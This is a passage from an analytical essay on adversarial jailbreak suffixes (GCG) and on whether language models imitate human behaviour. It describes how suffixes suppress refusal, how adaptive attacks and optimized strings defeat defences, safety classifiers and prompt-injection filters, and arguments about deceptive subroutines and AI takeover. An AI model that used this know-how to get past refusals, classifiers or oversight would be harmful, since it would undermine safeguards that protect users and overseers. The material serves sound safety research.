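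A knockout can show that the attack needs a pathway, but not that the pathway is enough. To test whether it is enough, the researchers used patching, which means copying part of the computation from one run into another. They took 300 pairs of prompts, each pair containing one successful and one failed attack on the same harmful request. Some of the failed prompts had a random suffix and others had a GCG suffix. The researchers copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, at every layer, and let the model continue. In most cases, the model then complied. Also copying the outputs at the first few answer tokens raised the compliance rate slightly, and copying beyond those tokens added little.

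The patch copies everything that attention brings to the template tokens, including whatever comes from the request. It therefore shows that these few tokens can carry the effect of a successful attack, but not how much of that effect comes from the suffix. To find that out, the researchers had to measure how much each part of the prompt contributes.

### The dominance score

Attention at any token adds up contributions from all the earlier ones, so it is possible to split the total by source. Let *a* be the total attention output at the last template token in one layer, and *s* the part of it that comes from the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues define the suffix's dominance score as:

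dominance = (*s* · *a*) ÷ (*a* · *a*)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. A part of the prompt scores high if its contribution is large and points the same way as the total. The scores of all parts add up to 1. The example below uses invented lists of two numbers, but real lists have thousands.

| Source | Contribution | Dot product with total | Dominance |
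|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 2) | 16 | 0.80 |
| Request | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Everything else | (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0.15 |
| Total | (4, 2) | 20 | 1.00 |

In one case, a GCG suffix was added to a request about bombs. The request's contribution began to fade after about the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated from about the fifteenth onward. This did not happen when a row of exclamation marks replaced the suffix.

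The researchers tested whether any forceful text would do the same by pairing 30 harmful requests with GCG suffixes and with five other kinds of suffix of similar length. The other kinds were random characters or words, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, insistent demands to begin with something harmless such as a greeting, and insistent demands to begin by agreeing. The dominance of the GCG suffixes, averaged over the upper half of the layers, was more than 1.5 times that of the other kinds.

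Plain demands to agree dominate the template tokens far less than the suffixes do. This comparison is the most informative because it tests whether a suffix is only a garbled instruction to say "Sure," and the result is further evidence that a suffix does more than that.

Dominance also partly explains universality. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 350 suffixes, averaged each one's dominance over a set of requests, and compared this average with the share of all 741 requests on which the suffix worked. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the suffixes in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.55 at layer 20, where it was near its strongest. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 suffixes, it reached 0.62 at layer 21.

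When the researchers looked only at attempts that the model refused, suffixes that worked on many other requests still had higher dominance. This is evidence that the correlation doesn't arise merely because complying with a request raises the suffix's dominance.

Still, a correlation of 0.55 is moderate. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, but dominance also varied widely among failed attacks, so a suffix needs something besides a large contribution. The direction in which it pushes the template tokens presumably matters too. Ben-Tov and colleagues mainly measured the size of the contribution. They didn't establish how it relates to the refusal direction or what the MLPs do with it. Dominance in the first and last layers was unrelated to universality, and they don't explain why the layers in between matter most. Their main analysis used a model with about two billion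 weights, far smaller than commercial models. The closest evidence for larger models is the loss of attention to the request in models with seven to nine billion weights.

### Reducing the suffix's influence

If dominance causes the attack to succeed, reducing it should make the attack fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this without retraining the model or identifying which tokens belonged to the suffix. They ranked the attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention score, then scaled the top 1% down to a tenth of their size. They tested this on 1,500 prompts per model. By design, 60% of these prompts were successful jailbreaks, so 60% is not GCG's normal success rate.

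| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Loss on AlpacaEval | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% | 2.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | 1.0 point | 0.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to harmless requests over those of an older OpenAI model. The small losses on both tests show that the models rarely depend on these few large contributions for ordinary tasks.

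This is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation, because most attacks failed even though the suffix stayed in the prompt. However, the effect was weakest on the largest of the three models. The suffixes also came from searches on the unmodified models, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who ran the search with it in place. Hu and colleagues used a different method, sharpening the attention scores within the user's message so that attention concentrated on fewer tokens, and this also made jailbreaks less successful.

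### Loss of harmfulness or loss of refusal

A suffix could stop a refusal either by keeping the model from representing the request as harmful or by making it comply even though it still represents the harm. The refusal direction alone can't show which happens, because it comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

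Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, or comply with harmful ones. They compared the model's activations in these cases with its activations for harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered. The activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's message, and mostly by whether the model was going to refuse at the last template token. The researchers used these groupings to find a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.

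To show that the directions have different effects, they described a user's request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. When they added the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, the model began to answer "Certainly," but when they added the refusal direction, it generally kept answering "No." The harmfulness direction thus changed the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly made it say no.

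By these measures, GCG suffixes appear mainly to weaken refusal. They generally reduced the refusal signal so far that the prompt resembled an accepted one, while the harmfulness signal often stayed high. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that uses only the harmfulness signal. Among successful jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, it classified 100% as harmful on Llama-2-7B, 91% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen2-7B. For jailbreaks that rephrased the request persuasively, the rates were 42%, 65% and 75%, so persuasion seems to make the request itself appear harmless more often than suffixes do.

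These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't rule out that gibberish by itself makes a message look harmful to the detector. But an earlier result points the same way. Arditi and colleagues cite *Representation Engineering*, another 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, which found that suffixes did not significantly alter a model's representation of harmfulness.

Other jailbreaks show that the harmfulness and refusal signals can fail separately. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds on Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt that assigned the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Automated rewriting of the request did the opposite, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. In all three cases, a harmfulness signal reappeared while the model was writing its answer, though it was weaker for requests disguised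 as code. For the persona prompt and the rewritten requests, the refusal signal also returned, but too late to change the answer, as one would expect from shallow refusal training. *HARC* did not test GCG, but evidence from Zhao and colleagues suggests that GCG suffixes most resemble the persona prompt.

The request can lose influence while the model still represents it as harmful, because researchers measured these two effects at different tokens. At the end of the user's message, the model can still represent the request as harmful. The template tokens that follow take most of their information from the suffix, so little information about that harm reaches the point where a refusal would form. The model still has access to the request, since it goes on to answer it. It probably draws on the request again once it starts writing, when the answer's tokens can attend to the request directly.

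No experiment has followed this whole sequence on a single set of suffixes, so it remains a reconstruction from several studies, mostly of small models. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) illustrates one practical obstacle. GCG was ineffective on both of the paper's models, so its analysis of how suffixes affect features for harm and refusal relied on suffixes from another source. It is also unclear what in a model's training makes particular strings attract so much attention. The search finds them by trial, and none of these studies explains their strong effect.

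If the reconstruction is right, the model still represents the request as harmful when it complies, so the suffix does not work by confusing the model about what the user wants. A person might misread a garbled message and help with something dangerous, and that mistake would fit the human-imitator claim fairly well. It is harder to find a human parallel for someone who still sees a request as harmful but complies only because twenty tokens of gibberish follow it.

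## How well the attack works on newer and defended models

Most of the success rates so far are for models from 2024 or earlier that had little defense besides their training. Since then, developers have released more capable models, and researchers have improved both the attacks and the defenses. Researchers have also become stricter about what counts as a success, which explains part of the difference between old and new rates.

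### What counts as a success

Many studies of GCG used phrase matching to measure success. A program searched each answer for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and recorded a success if it found none. This method also counts an answer as a success if it changes the subject, turns into nonsense or declines in unusual words.

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three open models. They used requests from AdvBench and a second set of requests for harmful code, such as a script that deletes a server's audit logs. They scored the answers by phrase matching and by asking GPT-4o whether each answer would meaningfully help someone do harm.

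| Model | AdvBench, phrase matching | AdvBench, GPT-4o judge | Harmful code, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% | 12.3% |

With the stricter judge, the attack's success rate on AdvBench fell by about a third for Qwen and two-fifths for Llama. Phrase matching didn't work at all for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, because the model reasons in writing before it answers and rarely uses stock refusals in that reasoning.

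Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack. That may be true, but the three models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. The search was also small, with 200 steps and 100 candidates per step. That is 20,000 exact evaluations, less than a tenth of the 256,000 in the original tests. A full search would probably succeed on GPT-OSS-20B more than 4% of the time.

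Tan and colleagues suggest that the model's rate may be higher on code because it checks its own reasoning for signs of harm, which are harder to spot in a request for a script.

Automated judges make mistakes too. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several with the majority votes of human readers on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers (its recall), and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

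*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results on answers that came from actual attacks, including GCG. Four widely used judges did little better than chance at matching human labels. One of them, when comparing a harmful GCG answer from Llama-3.1-8B with a harmless one, would have given the harmful answer the higher score only 64% of the time. The paper suggests correcting for false alarms:

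corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision of the judge

If a judge flags answers to 60% of requests but only half of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 30%.

The judges are probably better than a coin flip in ordinary use, though. The result applies to doubtful cases, because people labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. A ten-point difference between two attacks may still come from the judge, but the difference between Qwen2.5-0.5B and GPT-OSS-20B is probably too large for that.

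### Transfer to models from 2025

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction, for example by sending a message to the attacker. A program can check whether it did, which avoids the problem of judging text.

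Researchers in one study used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to surround a readable instruction with thirty optimized tokens. They then tested seven other models with strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B.

| Target | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
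| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect on a model in the same family that was almost sixty times larger, but they nearly always failed on other companies' models. In 2023, by contrast, single suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked on about a third of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2.

Results on agents and chatbots are only indirectly comparable, because an agent that obeys a stranger's instruction isn't overcoming a refusal in the same way as a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb. The agent also has to perform an exact action, while any form of compliance is enough from a chatbot.

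*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher transfer for harmful requests. Ordinary GCG suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 44.8% of the time on a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The suffixes may not have caused all of these successes, since the model may comply with some of the same requests without one. The judge was also one of the four that did poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The figure is therefore weak evidence that old suffixes still work on commercial models, but it is a reason not to treat the low rates from prompt injection as conclusive.

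Methods for finding these suffixes have also improved since 2023. Xiao and colleagues raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% with ordinary GCG to 78.7%, and *Claudini* (2026) reports methods that outperform more than thirty earlier ones.

A failed transfer shows even less about whether a model is vulnerable to any such suffix. Outsiders can't run GCG directly on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they don't have the weights. All of these commercial models date from 2025, and the rates may not apply to their newer successors.

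Gibberish is no longer the most effective kind of automated attack in such tests. When Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write readable injections, they succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 24% for GCG. The readable injections succeeded less than 5% of the time on GPT-5 itself, but repeated attempts with injections made for many tasks succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs.

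### How the test affects the result

The position of the optimized tokens can matter as much as the choice of model. Hofer and colleagues succeeded about 14% of the time on one group of tasks when they split thirty tokens evenly before and after the instruction. The rate was about 8% with all the tokens before the instruction and 3% with all of them after it. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) also found in *Beyond Suffixes* that moving the tokens substantially changes GCG's success rate on chat models. A model that withstands every suffix in a test may therefore still be vulnerable to optimized tokens elsewhere in the prompt.

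The attack's success also depends on how much computation the attacker uses. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computation needed to reach a given chance of success, rather than reporting one success rate for a fixed amount of computation. It compares Tulu3-8B, an open model, at successive stages of its training. Among the versions with chat training, the one trained only to imitate example answers was the hardest to attack. Later training on preferences, and then reinforcement learning, made the model easier to attack again.

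Meade and colleagues had found the opposite pattern across models, where those trained with preference optimization resisted suffixes best. Both results can be true if the content of the training matters more than its type. Preference training may strengthen refusals when the examples reward refusing, and weaken them when the examples mostly reward being helpful.

### Filtering and altering the input

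GCG suffixes have high perplexity, so Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejected any message with a higher perplexity than every plain request in AdvBench. It caught essentially every GCG attack on five models from 2023. But it also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, and a version that checked the message ten tokens at a time rejected 9%. Both rates are too high for a public chatbot.

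They then tried an adaptive attack, one designed with the defense in mind. They made the search favor low perplexity as well as compliance, but it was hard to achieve both. Their best version succeeded about half the time without the filter, but only about a third of its strings passed the stricter check. Optimized attacks that read like ordinary text now exist, and *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, a 2026 paper, reports that filters detect its prompts less often than those of other methods. A perplexity filter therefore works well against gibberish but not against all optimized attacks.

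A system can have another model paraphrase a suspicious message instead of rejecting it. Ideally, the paraphrase keeps the request and drops the suffix. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT for this, and the attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without the attack. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without the attack. Paraphrasing only helps if the model would refuse the request without the suffix, so the rate was still 88% on Alpaca, which complied with almost everything anyway.

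Paraphrasing prompts lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10 to 15%. An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model's weights can also attack that model. Jain and colleagues found a message that made a Llama-2 paraphraser reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly.

Retokenization, a milder change, leaves the text as it is but randomly splits some words into smaller tokens, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". At a moderate setting, this reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. It also made Vicuna comply with 11% of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6%. Refusal training seems to work less well on text split into unfamiliar tokens.

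Smoothing makes several copies of the message, randomly changes a few characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. For example, if a suffix had a 30% chance of still working on each altered copy, independently of the others, it would work on a majority of five copies about 16% of the time and a majority of eleven about 8% of the time.

The prompts in *Talking Nonsense* are fragile, which suggests that such odds are possible. But those prompts had to produce an exact sentence, and a jailbreak suffix may survive more changes because it only has to prevent a refusal. Running the model several times also takes more computation. A readable jailbreak is likely to keep its meaning after a few typos.

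### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training and rewards it for refusing. It is the strongest known defense for image classifiers, but generating GCG strings throughout a language model's training would take too much computation.

Jain and colleagues therefore trained Alpaca on prompts that people had written to elicit harmful answers instead. After this training, the model still complied with 95% of requests that had a GCG suffix, down from 96%. When they also trained it away from the harmful answers, it began repeating the same token in response to almost any prompt.

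Later defenses seemed much stronger until researchers designed attacks specifically for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, had allowed 2% of a fixed set of attacks but allowed 96% of theirs. They point to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection against new ones, and training helped only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it changed.

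Most of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues print are readable, so they don't show whether the training had removed the response to gibberish. *Claudini* shows that a large model trained specifically against injected instructions still responded to optimized tokens. It tested strings from GCG-style searches on the 70-billion-weight version of Meta SecAlign, with full access to the model's weights. The strings were meant to make the model write "Hacked" instead of doing its task. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, and the best new one succeeded every time.

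Another approach trains the model's internal representations instead of its refusals. Circuit Breakers, a method from 2024, aims to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful output, so that the model produces incoherent text instead of helping. Because the method doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, it should work however the attacker gets past the refusal. But Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against it on a standard set of harmful requests, using prompts proposed by a language model. Their result shows that the model could still be made to give harmful answers, but it doesn't show that a gibberish suffix would be enough.

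### Separate classifiers

Developers can also defend a chat model without changing it, by having a second model, called a classifier, check its inputs and outputs. If the classifier flags either, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. The classifier can catch readable attacks that a perplexity filter misses, and developers can update it without retraining the chat model.

A classifier is itself a neural network, so an attacker can search for inputs that fool it. Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers that detect prompt injections, with an attack that used the classifier's confidence score for each attempt. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful prompts looked like routine office messages, which a classifier can't block without also blocking legitimate ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers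 useful, because they stop unsophisticated attackers with little overhead.

Gibberish can also fool classifiers. *Claudini* targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons about whether a message violates a safety policy. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best new search method made the classifier label 80% as safe, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. The search used the classifier's weights, which attackers of a commercial system usually lack. A message that passes the classifier also has to make the chat model comply.

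### Blocking a string and removing the response

A commercial chatbot is often a model with filters around it, as Claude may have been in the 2023 tests, and users see only the whole system's behavior. Which part of the system stops an attack may not matter to a company that wants to prevent harm, but it matters for the human-imitator claim, which is about how the model itself behaves.

Perplexity filters and input classifiers block the suffix before it reaches the model, while paraphrasing, retokenization and smoothing alter it first. None of these defenses changes the model's weights, so without them the model would respond to the original suffix as before. Adversarial training, deeper refusal training and Circuit Breakers do change the weights, so only they can stop the model itself from complying when it receives the suffix.

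Even then, the failure of old suffixes does not show that the response is gone. To find out, researchers have to run a new search on the changed model, with its filters off and a large budget. For example, Qi and colleagues ran GCG on their more deeply trained Llama-2 and found the response weakened but not gone. Only the developers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can run such a search on those models. The low transfer rates could mean that the models have lost the response, or that they would still respond to strings that outsiders have been unable to search for.

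## Why a model trained on human text might stay within human behavior

Language models might stay within human behavior because developers train them to match human writing. This is a serious argument even if the newest models still respond to optimized gibberish.

The argument is clearest for a pretrained model. Suppose that after a certain message, people ask a question 70% of the time and change the subject the other 30%. A model that predicts these percentages has an average loss of 0.611, the lowest possible. If the model puts 10% of its probability on a reply that nobody gives and splits the rest 70/30, its loss rises to 0.716. The extra 0.105 is the KL divergence between people's replies and the model's, and training pushes it toward zero. Putting probability on replies that people don't give therefore raises the loss in every situation that the training text covers.

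The claim still allows a lot of bad behavior, since people lie, panic and write threats. It excludes only behavior that no human writer would show in the same situation.

### The argument from good imitation

Cohen and Hutter apply this idea to a single outcome, in which an AI system gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows its extinction. Their argument has three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction.
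2. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to distinguish from one.
3. A sufficiently advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

They conclude that such a learner would very likely not cause extinction.

The first premise combines a historical fact with the judgment that few people would accept extinction. The fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has had the opportunity. An advanced system might have it, so the historical record doesn't show what a person would do in its place. For that case, the premise has to rely on the judgment, which is plausible. The claim that few people would seize control would be much less plausible.

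The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Cohen and Hutter argue that powerful optimization is aimed at a safe target, being indistinguishable from humans, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe should justify every step of the story. They look for gaps in six such stories, but they do not specify how accurate the imitation has to be or derive a limit on its errors.

Cohen and Hutter trace to David Krueger the idea that a learner might learn to predict human actions with the rule "do this task optimally" because it is simpler than "do this task as a human would." The learner would then pursue the task by inhuman means, such as taking over the world to be sure of success. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to do that could also tell human plans from optimal ones. They add that a model of the whole dataset would be oddly complicated if it predicted human actions in most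 contexts and optimal ones in a few.

Another objection, based on work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that the model might contain a subroutine with its own goals, which imitates people during training to avoid being changed and pursues those goals afterward. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training the subroutine would be useful only for approving the output of whatever part of the network works out what a human would do. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually replace the subroutine or repurpose its weights. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends on how the network is built.

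These replies address subroutines and strategies that would make a system dangerous on purpose. An imitator can also fail without any hidden goal, because training never determined what it does in some unusual context. Such an error is unlikely to cause a takeover, which would take many coordinated steps. The conclusion about extinction can therefore be true even if the imitation is quite sloppy, but the human-imitator claim can't, because it covers every kind of behavior.

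Cohen and Hutter discuss unusual inputs only in response to a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator treats its own recent output as the start of a tale about a superintelligent AI and continues it by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely by default but accept that someone could cause it with the right prompt. Even then, they argue, the imitator would write what a human author would, and a human author can describe a character taking over the world but can't produce a plan that would work in reality.

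This reply depends on the prompt being something people might write, with a recognizable human continuation. Cohen and Hutter don't consider adversarial suffixes, and it is unclear how a person would continue a prompt that contains one.

They also limit their conclusion to imitation. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term a real danger, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than human-like. Chat models are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the argument applies less directly to them than to pretrained models.

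### Designing a system to reason as people do

A system could match what people write without producing it as people do. In 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture proposed building systems that also reason like people, an approach it called cognitive emulation. Such a system would play chess well for the same reasons people do. It would copy the steps of human thought rather than the brain's neurons.

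The purpose is to make the system's limits predictable. Laws and institutions depend on society's long experience of what people can do and how they fail. If developers could show that a system's abilities stay within the human range, and that it has them for human reasons, much of that experience would apply to the system too. Conjecture's proposed test is whether emulations could replace the human workers in any arrangement without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves.

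Conjecture did not think ordinary language models pass this test. It used "magic" to mean computation that works without anyone understanding why, and regarded large neural networks as mostly magic. Developers can predict how a model's loss will fall as they make it bigger, but not which abilities will appear. Conjecture gave the example of GPT-3, whose users were still finding new abilities and unexplained failures long after its release. It wanted to build systems from simpler parts and keep track of any part that nobody understood.

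The proposal is based on the premise that developers have to build in human-like limits deliberately because training on human text doesn't supply them, so it isn't evidence that language models stay within human behavior. Conjecture kept most technical details private, and critics objected that building human-like systems was a wish rather than a plan. Conjecture didn't expect the human mind to be especially robust in extremely unfamiliar conditions, but it saw an advantage in human-like systems because people know roughly where human thinking works.

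### Predicting a writer and being one

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI, objected to calling language models imitators. The models are trained to predict what a writer will write next, which he argued is a different and harder task than writing.

His clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Someone who writes the line "8051, 83, 97" picks 83 and 97 and multiplies them. A model given "8051" has to factor it to predict "83", and for large primes that is far beyond any person's ability. The same difference appears in ordinary text. To predict a news article, a model has to infer events that the reporter only had to write down. It also has to predict the particular spelling mistakes that a writer makes without trying.

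Yudkowsky concludes that nothing about the task limits a predictor to the intelligence of the people it predicts. He also concludes that it would be surprising if a system trained on such a different task thought as people do.

The first conclusion seems right, but it doesn't contradict the human-imitator claim. A perfect predictor would assign each continuation a probability equal to how often people write it. Text sampled from those predictions would be exactly as varied and flawed as human text, and would not show the predictor's extra intelligence.

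The second conclusion matters because real predictors are imperfect. A model that can't factor a large number gets the lowest loss by spreading its probability over many primes that might be right. Sampling from these predictions usually produces a wrong prime with no sign of doubt. The people who made such lists never did that, because they started from the primes and multiplied them. Good but imperfect prediction can therefore produce text unlike anything its human sources would write, even in a familiar format.

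We don't know how different the model's internal workings are from a person's. Some predictions are impossibly hard, but we can infer little from that about what a network of limited size will learn by attempting them. Human brains also predict their surroundings, a task with no upper limit on difficulty, yet they develop ordinary human abilities. The easiest way to predict a common human error may well be to reproduce the reasoning behind it. If so, training for prediction would make a model more like a person in some respects and less like one in others.

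### What a low loss guarantees

Defenders of the claim could set aside how the model works and rely on its measured accuracy. Training gives a guarantee about the average. Let *c* be a context, meaning all the text before the model's continuation, and let *P*(*c*) be its probability in human text. Let *D*(*c*) be the KL divergence between what people write after that context and what the model writes. If training has reduced the average divergence to at most *e*, then:

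sum over all contexts of *P*(*c*) × *D*(*c*) ≤ *e*

A KL divergence is never negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum. For any particular context, this gives:

*D*(*c*) ≤ *e* ÷ *P*(*c*)

A result called Pinsker's inequality translates this into a statement about behavior. For any kind of continuation, such as all those that comply with a request, it limits how far the model's probability can be from the human one:

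difference in probability ≤ √(*D*(*c*) ÷ 2)

The table shows what follows if *e* is 0.01, which would be an excellent imitation.

| Probability of the context | Limit on divergence | Limit on difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^-80 | 10^78 | none |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so Pinsker's inequality is informative only for contexts with a probability above 0.005. The last row is for a string of twenty tokens with a perplexity of 10,000, which has a probability of (1/10,000)^20, or 10^-80, by the model's own estimate. Other inequalities work better than Pinsker's for large divergences, but none gives a useful limit for a divergence of 10^78.

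The model might still behave as a human would after a gibberish suffix. We can't tell from a low average loss whether it does, because a context this rare adds almost nothing to the average.

However, almost every ordinary message fails the same test, and chat models still routinely answer new questions sensibly. At a perplexity of 60, roughly that of the natural prompts in *Talking Nonsense*, a twenty-token message has a probability of around 10^-36, and even two tokens have a probability well below one in 200. Even if each token were a choice between only two equally likely options, the guarantee would stop applying at the eighth token.

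Language models can respond to messages that never appeared in their training text because they generalize patterns from that text. So for nearly every real conversation, the claim that a model imitates humans depends on how the model generalizes, and the guarantee from the training loss gives it very little support.

The guarantee becomes more useful when we apply it to groups of contexts. If questions about gardening make up 1% of all contexts, their average divergence is at most 0.01 ÷ 0.01, or 1. Messages that end in unreadable strings are much rarer. If they made up one context in a million, the limit would be 10,000, which is again no limit in practice. Even when a group's average is low, a few contexts in it can have very high divergence, and searches like GCG look for those contexts.

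A new gardening question and an adversarial suffix are both extremely rare, but the question resembles many others that people have asked and answered, so it is reasonable to expect a model to handle it in the same way. The training text contains few cases similar to the suffix for the model to generalize from.

### Even an ideal imitator has doubts

A model with a low loss can also give replies that people never write, even in common situations. Suppose it gives one such reply 0.5% of the time. The divergence from people to the model is only about 0.005, because the loss measures how well the model predicts what people do write. The divergence from the model to people is infinite, because the model sometimes does what people never do. Cohen and colleagues point out that training on human behavior reliably keeps only the first divergence small.

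They also show that this matters for the KL penalty, which keeps a chat model close to its pretrained version. Raising the probability of the inhuman reply from 0.5% to 100% adds a penalty of only ln 200, or about 5.3. The chat model can therefore stay fairly close to the pretrained model, which is close to people, and still behave as no person would.

Their main theorem is about a Bayesian imitator, an idealized learner that considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator (the person it imitates). It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, then shifts weight toward programs that predict the demonstrator's actions well, and predicts with the weighted average. No real system could do this much computation, but the imitator represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning from evidence, so its problems are likely to affect more practical learners too.

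The proof concerns an event that has never happened before. For every program that describes the demonstrator, a slightly longer one makes identical predictions until that event and then predicts something else, such as actions that earn the highest possible reward. No evidence so far can distinguish the two, so the longer program has less weight only because of its length, with each additional bit halving its weight. If the extra instructions take ten bits, the longer programs together have at least 1/1,024 as much weight as the originals.

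When the event happens, the imitator must give the strange behavior some probability, even if the demonstrator would never act that way. A reinforcement learner could then adopt that behavior completely and incur a penalty of at most about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,024. Simple behaviors incur the smallest penalties because they need the fewest extra bits.

More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, it covers more of the simplest events, so the simplest event still missing from it takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description increases extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

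They also looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open pretrained model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. The agent earned a reward whenever another program rated the student's reply as positive, and its total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned the neutral score of 0.5. With a limit of 10, the teacher did the same less consistently.

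A budget of 10 is roughly enough to turn something Mixtral would do once in 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they're right, this behavior is more likely under Mixtral than among people.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The researchers also acknowledge that such behaviors rarely appear when a program just samples from the imitator, though they become common when reinforcement learning selects for them. The theorem is therefore compatible with a weak version of the human-imitator claim, in which a pretrained model rarely does anything inhuman unless something is optimizing for inhuman behavior.

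### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator could avoid much of this problem if it didn't have to act when it was unsure. Cohen and Hutter had already designed such a learner with Neel Nanda in 2022. It keeps learning while it acts, and it can hand any decision back to the demonstrator.

At each step, the learner compares the most probable models of the demonstrator and finds the lowest probability any of them gives each action. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose. The example below uses invented numbers for two models and two possible actions.

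| Situation | | Answer | Decline | Ask the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| | Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | – |
| | Imitator | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| New | Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| | Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | – |
| | Imitator | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The learner asks 5% of the time in the familiar situation, where the models nearly agree, and 70% of the time in the new one, where they disagree.

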